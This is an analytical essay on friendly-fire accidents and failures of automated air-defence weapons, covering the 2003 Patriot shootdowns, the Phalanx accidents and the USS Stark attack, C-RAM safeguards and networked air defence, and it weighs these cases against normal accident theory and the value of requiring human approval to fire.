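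The battery could also have queried Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, but nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighboring battery. McCarthy (2013) explains in an MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, that the battalion's data link normally carries IFF codes as well as tracks from other sensors. The late shipment had therefore weakened both the IFF check and the crew's ability to compare its tracks with those from other sensors. The board thought a wider picture would have made the crew more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

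Mode 1 might not have helped. If a power failure had disabled the whole transponder, the Tornado would not have replied in Mode 1 either. The board still counted the missing codes as a contributory factor.

The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training focused on generic threats and did not prepare them to spot false alarms. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado's path changed. But a crew who think a missile is about to hit their own radar have a strong reason not to wait.

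American and British investigators emphasized different causes. US Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder for the misidentification and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Ministry of Defence board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but thought the rules were too weak because they contained nothing to stop a crew from shooting down a friendly aircraft in self-defense once the computer had classified it as a missile.

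### Which mode, and how many seconds?

Scharre writes that the battery was in semi-automatic mode and that an operator accepted the computer's label and authorized the shot. The British summary does not name the mode, but it describes the crew as launching the missile and having time "to decide whether to engage", which fits Scharre's version.

Other evidence suggests that the battery was in automatic mode. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, called Patriot's operating protocol in the war "largely automatic". Hawley recalls that after the Tornado was lost, commanders tried to find a way to add a second look while the system "could remain in automatic engagement mode". The word "remain" implies that automatic was already the usual mode. But both statements are about Patriot units in general, and crews could set the mode for ballistic missiles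 separately. This battery was more likely in semi-automatic mode, though the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

If Scharre is right, an operator had to approve the shot at the Tornado and did so. Anyone who proposes requiring operator approval to prevent shootdowns like those of 2003 has to explain why it did not prevent this one.

The sources also differ on how long the crew had to decide. The RAF board put the time at about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report for the Army Research Laboratory, put it at "less than 10 seconds". Neither source states the point from which it measured the time.

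The two figures may measure different things. The Tornado met the missile criteria only when it began to descend, and the interceptor hit it shortly afterwards. The classification, the decision to fire and the interceptor's flight must all have fitted into that interval. So the crew may have had a minute before a real missile would have reached them, and used less than ten seconds of it. If so, training had made the engagement more tightly coupled than the threat required. But if they had only ten seconds, they hardly had time for any check beyond a glance at the screen. McCarthy thinks a call to headquarters through the relay would have been too slow.

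### The F-16 that fired first

On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked onto an F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an AGM-88, a missile that homes in on radar emissions, which damaged the radar but injured no one, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board says the F-16 attacked a battery "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system".

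It is less certain why the radar locked on. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that the crew had left the system running automatically while they took cover, and that the system had mistaken the jet for an enemy. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* described the lock as preparation for firing. If both reports are right, nobody was at the console to exercise the veto that automatic mode depends on, and the pilot interrupted the firing sequence.

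The pilot had reason to be suspicious. The National Interest's *Fact* quotes the air power analyst Benjamin Lambeth, who wrote that several allied crews had to release radar-confusing chaff, maneuver hard and radio for help when Patriot radars locked onto them. By then, pilots also knew about the Tornado shootdown. That first mistake may have made the second more likely, because it gave pilots a reason to treat a radar lock as dangerous even in friendly territory.

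The battery was hit by an anti-radiation missile, the kind of weapon that another crew had mistaken the Tornado for. None of the Patriot engagements that Hawley counts in the campaign was against such a missile. The broad criteria had thus led to the loss of a friendly aircraft, while the only anti-radiation missile known to have struck a battery was not intercepted.

### The F/A-18

False missile tracks had troubled Patriot crews before the invasion began. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, described spending weeks as a television reporter with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait. Once, soldiers in its operations center were watching what appeared on their screens as an incoming ballistic missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, threw open the door and yelled at them not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

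More often the screens showed missiles where there was nothing. Officers told Riggs they had never seen this before Kuwait. Raytheon's trainer could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks, so the crews could not practice recognizing them. A battery in Jordan had already encountered the same problem, but an internal Army report found that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

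After the Tornado was lost, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby, which blocked firing even in automatic mode. This gave them the second look that Hawley describes.

Ten days after the Tornado, on 2 April, two F/A-18s were returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk past Karbala in central Iraq. Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of them. UPI (2003) reported that in his last e-mail home, White had named avoiding Patriots among his main concerns. Central Command's findings, as The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported them, and Hawley's account together give this sequence:

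1. One battery took White's jet for an Iraqi ballistic missile and told the battalion's command post, which designated its path as a missile track.
2. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also reported a missile and concluded that it was itself a target.
3. The matching reports made the operators at all three places "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.
4. The tactical director at the command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."
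5. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired.

Two PAC-3 interceptors destroyed the jet. Hawley says the tactical director had meant only to prepare for a shot, and either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

In The Washington Post's version of step 4, the command center instead ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the official summary, in which the center ordered the battery "to launch status". This is closer to Hawley's version. Riggs's sources also described an order to bring the launchers up. An order about readiness is more likely than a direct order to fire, but no public source gives a recording or transcript. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

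The accounts are harder to reconcile on what the radar had detected. Central Command said the batteries misidentified the jet. In Hawley's later account, electromagnetic interference produced a false track where there was no missile or aircraft, and the PAC-3's seeker then found White's jet nearby.

In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and longtime critic of Patriot, offered an explanation that could connect the two accounts. He suggested that batteries close together picked up each other's radar signals, and that their computers could then have created false targets and matched them with real aircraft in the area. He also thought the interceptors had made large course corrections to reach the jets, which would mean something was wrong with their homing as well. Postol formed this hypothesis as an outside expert, without access to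 the classified data.

Whether the system was tracking a mislabeled jet or a phantom affects whether an operator could have caught the error. Riggs reports that the crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone did. The tab might have exposed a mislabeled jet. But a phantom's computed speed might have looked like a missile's, in which case the check would have reinforced the crew's mistaken belief that it was a missile.

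An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort after launch. Hawley considered the recommendation hindsight, since the crews had done as the Army had trained them. The crew had only a few seconds between launch and impact, according to Riggs, and their screens then showed that a missile had been destroyed. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

### The crew that waited

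White's wingman was also nearly shot down. Riggs's sources said the second F/A-18 changed from an unknown aircraft to a ballistic missile on the screen of another battery about 100 miles to the south. That battery had orders to launch, but its officers had more time because they were farther back, and they held fire while they examined the flight data.

The next day, the battery that had shot down White displayed 15 ballistic missiles at once and lost contact with the command post. It had authority to fire in those circumstances, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. Riggs had left the unit by then and relied on unnamed Army sources for both episodes, so his accounts of them are weaker evidence than his accounts of the scenes he witnessed.

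If these accounts are accurate, they are the best evidence from 2003 that a human check can work. The officers who waited had more time and looked at the measurements behind the label, while those who ignored the 15 missiles had just learned how wrong the screen could be. The accounts support Scharre's claim that people stopped the shootdowns from turning into mass fratricide, but they also show its limit, because the crew in the second episode became skeptical a day too late to save White.

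Scharre also considered the cause of the F/A-18 shootdown rare enough that it probably would not have recurred, while the conditions behind the Tornado shootdown could easily have come up again. Riggs's account counts against the first judgment, because it describes false missile tracks as frequent before the war and again the day after White's death. The full sequence of events that led to the F/A-18 launch may have been rare, but the kind of false track that began it was common.

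### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

The Defense Science Board task force met from August 2003 to June 2004 and published a short summary of its classified report. It judged Patriot a substantial success in its assigned mission, defense against ballistic missiles. Patriot had no air defense role in the war, only a right to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. The task force found that each fratricide had involved a complex chain of failures and that the data were often too poor to establish exact causes, but it identified three shortfalls.

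The first was IFF. Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. An Army lessons-learned briefing obtained by Government Executive gave one reason for the failures. In earlier tests and exercises, so many units had interrogated aircraft that the transponders were overloaded and stopped answering properly. Each interrogation, though meant as a safety check, therefore made it slightly less likely that the next battery would get a reply.

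The next problem was situational awareness, the operators' grasp of what was flying around them. The task force wrote that the links and methods for sharing and matching tracks among Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft were "simply not there", although military planners tended to assume that this happened routinely. It also wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The Army briefing reached a similar view and recommended that commanders avoid having batteries operate on their own.

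The third shortfall was in Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software. Crews relied on a mostly automatic protocol and trusted its results. That would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the few enemy missiles arrived among thousands of friendly flights. The task force wanted operators to have more oversight and control of the system's major actions, supported by new software, displays and training. The Army's briefing went further, recommending that crews operate the systems manually.

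Giving operators more control would have helped most with the F/A-18, where a separate fire command would have made the tactical director's order harmless. For the Tornado, the benefit depends on which mode the battery was in. If an operator had already approved the shot, a second approval based on the same label and silent transponder would have added little. The task force's other proposals, a working Mode 4 and safe return corridors for aircraft, address that case more directly.

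The task force also expected future wars to be more demanding, with operators having to fight aircraft and missiles at the same time. Operators would then have less time for the checks the task force wanted them to make.

### Three explanations

Hawley and Scharre both call the shootdowns normal accidents in Perrow's sense. Scharre argues that three independent safeguards failed together in the Tornado shootdown: the computer's classification, the IFF and the human operator. The failure of one or two would have been manageable.

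The safeguards were not independent, however. Patriot used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for recognizing a hostile missile, so the failed transponder contributed directly to the wrong label. The crew then saw the label and the missing reply, which looked like two separate signs of an enemy, but anyone who weighed both was counting the missing reply twice. A shared cause of this kind fits Perrow's idea of complexity, but it also makes the accident much less of a coincidence than three separate failures would be.

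Hawley argues that what happened in 2003 was a normal accident because Patriot combined unreliable automation with a task people do poorly, watching a machine for hours and then intervening correctly within seconds. Under those conditions, he thinks, some mistakes will always get through. But Hawley also says he warned the Army. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers of automating air defense, and a warrant officer on the Army's investigating team later told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war.

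An accident that someone predicted 11 years earlier is hard to present as unforeseeable. Hawley answers that specialists can predict the kinds of errors that will occur but not when or how often. This is reasonable, but it makes "normal" mean recurrent and built into the design. Perrow's theory also requires that no one could have foreseen the particular combination of failures, and Hawley's answer does not show this.

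McCarthy's thesis applies Leveson's control theory to the Tornado and finds missing controls or feedback at every level of command:

- The airmen believed that their IFF was working and had no warning to correct them.
- The air wing checked only Mode 4 before takeoff.
- The battery's crew believed that Mode 4 alone would identify friends.
- Battalion headquarters let the battery operate without a second means of identification and did not have it narrow the missile criteria.
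- The air and land commands had liaison officers at each other's headquarters, yet planners wrote the approach procedures without allowing for the Patriot batteries.

This explains more than a list of broken parts does. According to McCarthy, the battery was operating without its data link because someone had decided that protecting troops from missiles justified a reduced air picture. That may have been a sensible choice at the time. The theory's focus is the check that should have come with it, such as a rule that no battery may operate alone with only one working IFF mode.

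McCarthy's analysis relies on the two official summaries for its facts about the accident, so its explanations of decisions at the higher levels are partly inference. It also makes no comparison with batteries that had the same gaps but did not fire on anyone.

A simpler explanation is that the Army and its contractors knew about the defects and did not fix them. In *Machine Failing*, Ding argues that military software reaches its users too late for their complaints to change the design. One of Ding's examples is a Patriot failure in 1991, when an Iraqi Scud killed 28 soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia. A timing error that grew the longer the computer ran had spoiled Patriot's tracking. Specialists knew of the error and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

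There is a good deal of evidence for this view of 2003 as well:

| Weakness | Who had seen it before the shootdown | Aircraft affected |
|---|---|---|
| Computer mistakes aircraft for missiles | Army testers, in a series of operational tests (Hawley) | Both |
| Mode 4 often gets no reply | Units in training exercises (Defense Science Board) | Tornado |
| Radar shows false ballistic missiles | Batteries in Jordan and Kuwait (Riggs) | F/A-18 |
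| "Ready" means "fire" in automatic mode | No public record of a warning | F/A-18 |

Hawley writes that, for the first of these, the Army did not fully correct the software or tell the crews about the problem. Developers had assumed that operators would compensate for the computer's mistakes, but nobody tested the assumption. The official position was that the system could not confuse an aircraft with a missile, so operators had no reason to look for that error.

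The weakness of this explanation is that a complicated weapon always has many known defects, and most of them never kill anyone. Even if the Army had known about each defect in the table, it would not have known which ones would coincide. In a later test of software written partly to correct the wartime problems, Hawley's team again saw mistaken shots at friendly aircraft. The underlying problem may be hard to remove, as Perrow's theory would suggest, or the Army may still not have trained its crews properly, which was Hawley's own complaint.

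Known defects and missing controls together explain nearly everything about the Tornado shootdown, and the two explanations largely describe the same facts. Normal accident theory adds little beyond the point that the checks were linked. It explains more about the F/A-18 shootdown.

### Linear or complex?

The Tornado accident followed the ordinary order of an engagement. The aircraft's transponder did not reply, the computer applied its criteria, the crew believed the result, and the battery fired. An engineer who knew how broad the criteria were could have predicted that a descending jet with a failed transponder was in danger. The power failure, which gave no warning, and the missing communications equipment, which weakened two checks at once, were harder to foresee.

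In the F/A-18 case, each report of a missile made the others more believable, although the same interference may have misled all the batteries. If Postol is right, placing more batteries close together increased both the number of false tracks and the number of reports that seemed to confirm them. The operators also had to deal with a launcher arrangement that was only days old.

The eight questions used earlier to score Patriot in general can be applied to each case, with 3 again meaning complex or tightly coupled:

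| Question | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Does one part do several jobs? | 3 | 3 |
| Are there feedback loops? | 1: battery largely cut off from others | 3: reports reinforced each other |
| Is the crew's information indirect? | 3 | 3 |
| Is the system hard for the crew to predict? | 2: criteria too broad | 3: phantom tracks, new launcher rule |
| **Complexity total (4–12)** | **9** | **12** |
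| Is there little time to wait? | 2 or 3: a minute or ten seconds | 3 |
| Is the order of steps fixed? | 2: crew probably chose when to fire | 3: launch followed from "ready" |
| Is there no substitute for this shot? | 2 | 2 |
| Is there little slack? | 3: no data link or second IFF mode | 2: several batteries watching |
| **Coupling total (4–12)** | **9 or 10** | **10** |

These scores rest on knowledge of what went wrong, so they describe the cases but cannot test Perrow's theory. They suggest that the two shootdowns were about equally tightly coupled and differed mainly in complexity. The Tornado case is the more linear of the two, but its complexity score is still well above Phalanx's 6.

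### How the safeguard became a trigger

The standby rule is the clearest example in the 2003 record of Perrow's warning that safeguards can create new accidents. Before the rule, launchers were normally ready, and the engagement mode determined whether the system would fire by itself. Under the rule, launchers were kept on standby, and their status determined this instead. With the mode left in automatic, an order to bring launchers to ready amounted to permission to fire.

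That permission was also split between the batteries' crews, who had set the mode, and an officer at the command post, who controlled the launchers. Neither half was dangerous alone. The officer who gave the order needed to know the batteries' mode, and apparently nothing at the command post made it obvious.

The rule may even have encouraged an early order. Bringing launchers to ready takes some of the few seconds available against a ballistic missile, so a careful officer would want to do it first and keep checking the track in the meantime. That would have been the right way to gain time in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it ended the second look that the rule was supposed to provide.

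Still, this was a simple interaction by Perrow's standards. Listing the four combinations of mode and launcher status would have revealed the problem. Commanders introduced the rule during an invasion, with little chance to test it. They could have switched the batteries to semi-automatic mode instead, but that would have slowed the response to real ballistic missiles, which Central Command still expected.

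After White's death, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, took away the batteries' authority to fire without specific permission for each shot, even in self-defense. Hawley thought this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before permission can. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to engage, so the new rule never prevented a crew from stopping one.

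## Phalanx accidents and the attack on USS Stark

Phalanx depends on far fewer outside links than Patriot. It scored 6 out of 12 for complexity and 12 out of 12 for coupling, which makes it the best available example of a linear but tightly coupled weapon. If Perrow is right, its accidents should have short, foreseeable causes, and its crews should have almost no chance to stop them. Three well-known accidents allow a rough check of this prediction. The attack on the frigate Stark was the opposite failure, because real missiles arrived and the gun never fired.

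### Three accidents

The only fatal accident of the three is also the least documented. On October 11, 1989, the amphibious ships El Paso and Iwo Jima were holding a gunnery exercise about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia. Rounds or fragments from El Paso's Phalanx struck two people aboard Iwo Jima, killing the ship's navigator. The gun's mode and target are not publicly established, so the accident can't be used as evidence for or against automatic engagement.

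The Phalanx's mode is known for the second accident. On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate Jarrett had its Phalanx in automatic mode two to three miles from the battleship Missouri, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents*. Missouri released chaff, a cloud of reflective material that draws radar-guided missiles away from a ship, and Jarrett's gun fired a short burst at the chaff. About four rounds hit the battleship. One went through a thin bulkhead and a guest cabin, but there were no casualties.

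The U.S. Department of Defense calls this incident a malfunction but does not explain it. The gun may instead have worked as designed, if the chaff met its threat criteria. But chaff drifts slowly, and a test meant to pick out fast missiles should reject it, so the cause remains uncertain.

The sources also disagree about what prompted the chaff. The Pentagon account links it to a real Iraqi missile, which a British destroyer shot down. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places the burst later that day, during a false alarm. In that version, Iraqi troops blew up an oil well, another British ship mistook the smoke for a missile launch, Missouri released chaff, and Jarrett's gun fired at it.

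In both versions, one ship's defense set off another's. Phalanx is simple on its own, but a group of ships has more possible interactions. On the same eight questions, the Jarrett case scores about 8 for complexity, close to the Tornado's 9. The crew had no camera picture, which only later mounts provide, and they had to predict how the gun would react to another ship's chaff.

In the third accident, in June 1996, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yuugiri shot down an American A-6E attack jet that was towing a target for the ship during an exercise west of Hawaii. The two crew members ejected with minor injuries, and Yuugiri rescued them. Japanese officials at first suspected a mechanical fault. They said the gun was supposed to be programmed so it could not shoot down the plane, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996).

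The Japanese inquiry blamed human error. It found that the gunnery officer had ordered fire before anyone contacted the plane to confirm its position, and that the captain had failed to catch the mistake, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996).

How early the order came depends on the length of the tow cable, which is disputed. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* cites an American figure of about 2.5 miles and a Japanese one of 100 meters. The jet was flying at 340 knots, or 175 meters per second. With the long cable, the target would have trailed the jet by 23 seconds, so an order only seconds too early could have left the jet as the only object in range. With the short cable, the target would have trailed by about half a second, too little for any timing of the order to keep the jet safe.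 The inquiry's finding therefore makes more sense if the cable was long.

The inquiry's published findings do not identify which mode Yuugiri's Phalanx was in. "Order to fire" could have meant pressing the button in manual mode or switching the gun to automatic. Phalanx selects the target in both modes, so a person who gives permission without checking what the gun is tracking adds little protection.

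### When a simple weapon is safe enough

The dangers in these accidents were easy to foresee, and planners could have worked around them. A ship was within reach of stray rounds, a nearby ship used a standard countermeasure, and a jet flew ahead of the target it was towing. The false tracks and changed launcher rules behind the F/A-18 shootdown are much harder to foresee and plan around.

Scharre argues that people control an autonomous system by predicting what it will do, so that they use it only where it will behave properly, and by correcting it when it goes wrong. Once Phalanx has opened fire, operators have very little time to correct it, so nearly all their control has to come from prediction. Scharre thinks the risks of extremely simple autonomous weapons may be manageable if operators use them only in limited, controlled conditions. The accidents support that condition, because even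 a simple gun did harm when friendly ships or aircraft were close by.

Phalanx's short range also limits the harm it can do. The gun cannot hit an airliner 15 kilometers away, as Vincennes did, and it soon runs out of ammunition. The three accidents killed one person, though the A-6 crew were lucky to survive.

The accident count cannot be turned into a rate because there is no public figure for how many hours Phalanx guns have spent in automatic mode near friendly aircraft. *Last line of defense*, a page from the gun's maker, RTX, lists Phalanx aboard every class of US surface combatant and in the fleets of 24 allied nations. Three accidents are few for so many guns, but if crews seldom use automatic mode, the low count mainly reflects their caution.

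### How Stark's gun came to do nothing

Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, shared this caution and normally kept the gun in manual mode. On the evening of May 17, 1987, an Iraqi Mirage jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate in the central Persian Gulf. Both hit the ship, killing 37 sailors.

The sequence below comes from the factual findings of the U.S. Navy's investigation, which the Navy released with the opinions blacked out (U.S. Navy, 2018), except for the distance at the first launch, which comes from a 1988 article by the U.S. Naval Institute. Distances are in nautical miles.

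| Local time | Iraqi aircraft | Aboard Stark |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | Not yet on the ship's radar | Phalanx operator leaves for the toilet |
| 2103 | 43 miles away | Officer in charge tells a sailor to wait before sending a radio warning |
| 2105 | Turns toward the ship at 32.5 miles | Nobody notices the turn |
| 2107 | Fires first missile at 22.5 miles | Officer sees the turn, sends for the captain and orders a warning |
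| 2108 | Fires second missile | Ship sends two warnings; a technician arms the chaff launchers |
| 2109 | About 10 miles away | Radar locks on to the aircraft; first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later |

Brindel said that the gun was in manual, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*. The U.S. Navy found that the crew had left it on stand-by throughout the attack. In manual, Phalanx looks for threats and recommends firing. Because the crew never switched the gun to that mode, Stark's operators had no recommendation to accept or reject.

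To use Phalanx, the crew needed to do four things:

1. Put someone at the gun's controls.
2. Switch it from stand-by to manual or automatic.
3. Turn the ship, because the missiles were coming from 30 degrees to the left of the bow, near the edge of the gun's field of fire.
4. In manual, fire during the 16 seconds or so that each missile would spend within range.

The turn would have taken longest. Suppose Stark could turn one degree per second and needed to turn 60 degrees to put the missiles squarely on its side. An Exocet flying at 300 meters per second takes about 139 seconds to cover 22.5 nautical miles and comes within the gun's 5-kilometer range about 122 seconds after launch. The officer would have had about a minute after the first launch to order the turn. An order given when the aircraft turned toward the ship would have allowed roughly two more minutes.

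The time was short but probably sufficient for a crew at their posts. The officer in charge noticed the aircraft's turn at about the time of the first launch, when a prompt order might still have worked, but did not know that a missile was in the air. A lookout had first reported a bright light on the horizon as a surface contact. When the lookout later called out an inbound missile, the message reached the bridge and a sailor in the combat information center, but not the officer.

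The crew spent much of the remaining time getting into position. No one was operating the weapons control console, and the officer sent there had to ask the ship's second-in-command to get out of the seat. The technician who armed the chaff launchers had to go outside to do it, which took about 45 seconds. Stark never turned, and it fired no weapons or chaff.

The crew also disagreed about how ready the ship was supposed to be. Brindel believed it was at readiness condition "III Yellow", while the officer in charge and two others on watch thought it was at the lower "III White". According to the U.S. Naval Institute, this was why the weapons console had not been started up. As a result, the crew could not fire when they needed to. In the F/A-18 shootdown, an officer similarly gave an order without knowing, or remembering, what mode the batteries were in, which led to a shot nobody intended.

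### Would automatic mode have saved the ship?

In automatic mode, Phalanx would not have had to wait for an operator to return from the toilet. The U.S. Naval Institute argues that the officer in charge should have switched Phalanx to automatic, locked a fire-control radar on to the aircraft and changed course as soon as the Mirage turned toward the ship. It points to the destroyer Coontz, which had met an Iraqi Mirage three days earlier. Its crew asked the pilot for identification, turned the ship broadside, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. That aircraft never turned toward the ship, so the encounter shows that a crew could prepare in time, but not that the preparations would have stopped an attack.

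Even in automatic, the gun might well have failed to stop the missiles. Unless the ship turned, they might have stayed in the gun's blind zone. The mount had also been failing a test intermittently because of a badly connected wire in its elevation circuits. Brindel knew about the failures but did not report them, because the ship's combat systems officer had said the gun still worked in an emergency setting. The crew had not fired it for calibration or training in eight weeks because they wrongly believed they could do so only in approved gunnery areas. There is no evidence that the gun was inoperable, but a small aiming error is enough to miss a missile.

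False alarms had helped put the ship in this position. One of the men on electronic watch had switched off the audible missile warning because, he said later, it went off too easily and distracted him from other signals. Brindel had avoided automatic mode for fear of a mistaken shot. Both decisions were reasonable ways to avoid one kind of error, but they made the crew more likely to miss a real attack.

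The crew also found past experience reassuring. Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 similar missions in the previous nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American warships. Briefers had told the crew that a deliberate attack was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. Their orders permitted self-defense and included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." The officer in charge gave little weight to the possibility that this pilot would fire.

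In June 2025, the crew of the American destroyer Thomas Hudner, with much newer equipment than Stark's, handled a similarly late threat. The ship hit an attack drone with a missile less than a mile away, which revealed a second drone already too close for missiles. The ship's combat system selected the 5-inch gun, whose third shot destroyed the drone a few hundred feet from the ship, according to Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* (2026). Hudner fared better than Stark partly because its weapons were already in use when the second drone appeared.

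### C-RAM and its two safeguards

The Army needed a gun that could react to incoming rockets and mortar rounds without hitting the helicopters and transports using the same bases. It put Phalanx on land as part of C-RAM and fielded the intercepting guns between 2005 and 2007, according to the U.S. Army's *Weapon Systems 2011* (2011). C-RAM's two safeguards, as Scharre describes them, are no-fire sectors around friendly aircraft and an operator's approval of every target.

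No-fire sectors and operators guard against different mistakes. A sector works even if no one notices a problem, and it protects an aircraft even if the gun has locked on to something else in the same direction. A similar sector around Missouri would have stopped Jarrett's burst, whether or not the chaff looked like a missile. But a sector cannot protect an aircraft the computer has not registered. The operator might catch that error, especially with the infrared camera on newer mounts, which provides information independent of the radar.

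A drawback of sectors is that the gun cannot engage a rocket passing through one while the aircraft is there. Sectors also require reliable tracks of friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army lists separate Sentinel radars and shared command software among the things C-RAM depends on. The land version is therefore less self-contained than the naval gun. Its safeguards protect against foreseeable accidents, but they add complexity and can fail if a link or a track fails.

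The operator has to approve quickly. Ignoring air resistance, a round fired at 45 degrees at a target 4 kilometers away is in flight for about 29 seconds (√(2 × 4,000 / 9.81)). If the radar takes five seconds to establish a track and the gun must open fire ten seconds before impact, the operator has about 14 seconds to decide. That is enough time to look at a picture and check for an aircraft, but hardly enough to investigate anything odd.

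Bode and Watts argue that operators must know how a system selects targets, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the machine's choice. These conditions are easier to meet with C-RAM than with Patriot because the C-RAM operator has a narrower decision to make. A falling mortar round looks nothing like a helicopter, but a fast jet on a descending path can resemble a missile in the data.

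A base can also survive a missed interception more easily than a frigate can. In August 2021, attackers fired five rockets at Kabul airport during the American withdrawal. Defense Daily reported that C-RAM destroyed one, three landed outside the airfield, and one landed inside without harming anyone. An Exocet that reaches a frigate usually does harm. The Kabul outcome does not show whether the approval step prevented C-RAM from intercepting more of the rockets.

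### What approval costs

Requiring human approval to fire can save lives by stopping mistaken shots, but it can also lead to deaths by delaying or preventing necessary ones. Whether it saves lives overall depends on how often the objects that meet the gun's threat criteria are missiles. Suppose approval stops 90 percent of mistaken shots but also prevents 20 percent of the successful shots that an automatic gun would have made. Suppose also that a mistaken shot kills an aircrew of two and a missile that gets through kills 37 people, the number killed by the two missiles that hit Stark. Approval then saves lives overall only if fewer than about one in five of the objects that meet the criteria are missiles.

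If each mistaken shot would instead kill 290 people, as the one from Vincennes did, approval is better unless more than 97 percent of the objects are missiles. These percentages are invented, but they show why the same rule may not suit every weapon. Phalanx engages objects within a few kilometers of the ship, where airliners seldom fly, so its mistakes will usually kill fewer people than those of a long-range missile. Its short range therefore justifies automatic fire at least as well as its simplicity does.

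On this reasoning, Brindel's usual preference for manual mode was defensible in a gulf full of harmless aircraft, but not after an armed jet turned toward the ship, because the chance of a real missile had then risen sharply. A crew that keeps its gun in manual when conditions are quiet has to notice such a change and switch modes in time. Aboard Stark, nobody noticed the turn for about two minutes, and the gun's operator was out of the room.

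## Networked air defense and the 2024 Gettysburg shootdown

In some of the earlier cases, another unit had information that the crew needed. Officers aboard the frigate Sides judged Flight 655 harmless while Vincennes was preparing to fire, and in 2003 a Patriot battery had no data link for comparing its tracks with those of other units. Networks are meant to close such gaps by letting ships, batteries and aircraft share tracks. The most advanced ones also let a unit fire at a target that only another unit can detect. The cruiser USS Gettysburg was part of such a network in December 2024, when it shot down a fighter from its own carrier group.

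### From shared tracks to shared shots

On an ordinary data link, each unit builds tracks from its own sensors and sends out each track's data, including its number, position, speed and identity. The main American and NATO link is Link 16, a jam-resistant radio network. Aircraft on Link 16 also report their own position and identity in precise participant location and identification (PPLI) messages, so a jet can still appear as friendly if the ship has missed its IFF reply.

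Software in each unit then has to work out which reports describe the same object, a step called correlation. It compares positions, speeds and headings, and merges tracks that agree closely enough. If the limit for agreement is too wide, it may merge two aircraft flying close together, and if the limit is too narrow, it may show one aircraft twice. Even a small bearing error matters at long range, since an error of one degree shifts the apparent position of an aircraft 100 km away by 1.75 km.

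Units in the Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) share radar measurements as well as finished tracks. Each unit runs the same software on the pooled data, so all of them should produce the same tracks. Pooling also makes the tracks more accurate. For example, one radar might measure an aircraft's range to within 30 meters but its sideways position only to within 300. A second radar with the same errors, viewing the aircraft at a right angle to the first, is precise in the direction where the first is poor. Weighting each measurement by the inverse of its squared error gives an uncertainty of 1/√(1/30² + 1/300²), or just under 30 meters, in both directions.

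A track that accurate may be good enough to guide a missile. In trials off Hawaii in 1996, the cruiser Lake Erie used data from a radar on a mountain to hit target drones below the ship's horizon.

A shared track gives a crew more time to decide, even if the crew waits for its own radar before firing. In the earlier example, a crew relying on its ship's own radar had seven seconds to decide whether to fire at a sea-skimming missile traveling at 900 meters per second. If an aircraft reports the same missile at 100 km, the crew has about 88 seconds.

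The Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) applies the same idea on land. It replaces the separate control stations of Patriot and other systems with common command posts, and it connects each radar and launcher to the network individually. If a Patriot battery's radar fails, the battery's launchers can use another radar's track. In Perrow's terms, having a substitute radar loosens the coupling. IBCS also gives one crew more tracks and more types of weapon to manage.

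Both programs had trouble with software. In 1998 the Navy kept two cruisers, Hue City and Vicksburg, from a deployment because CEC and a new version of the Aegis software did not work properly together. The Army's 2016 user test of IBCS exposed enough software problems to delay the decision to start production by about four years. In a second test in August 2020, soldiers used IBCS to destroy two stand-ins for cruise missiles with Patriot interceptors, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in 2023. Although a few planned shots can prove that the network is able to guide a missile, they cannot establish how often it will duplicate or mislabel a track when many aircraft are flying.

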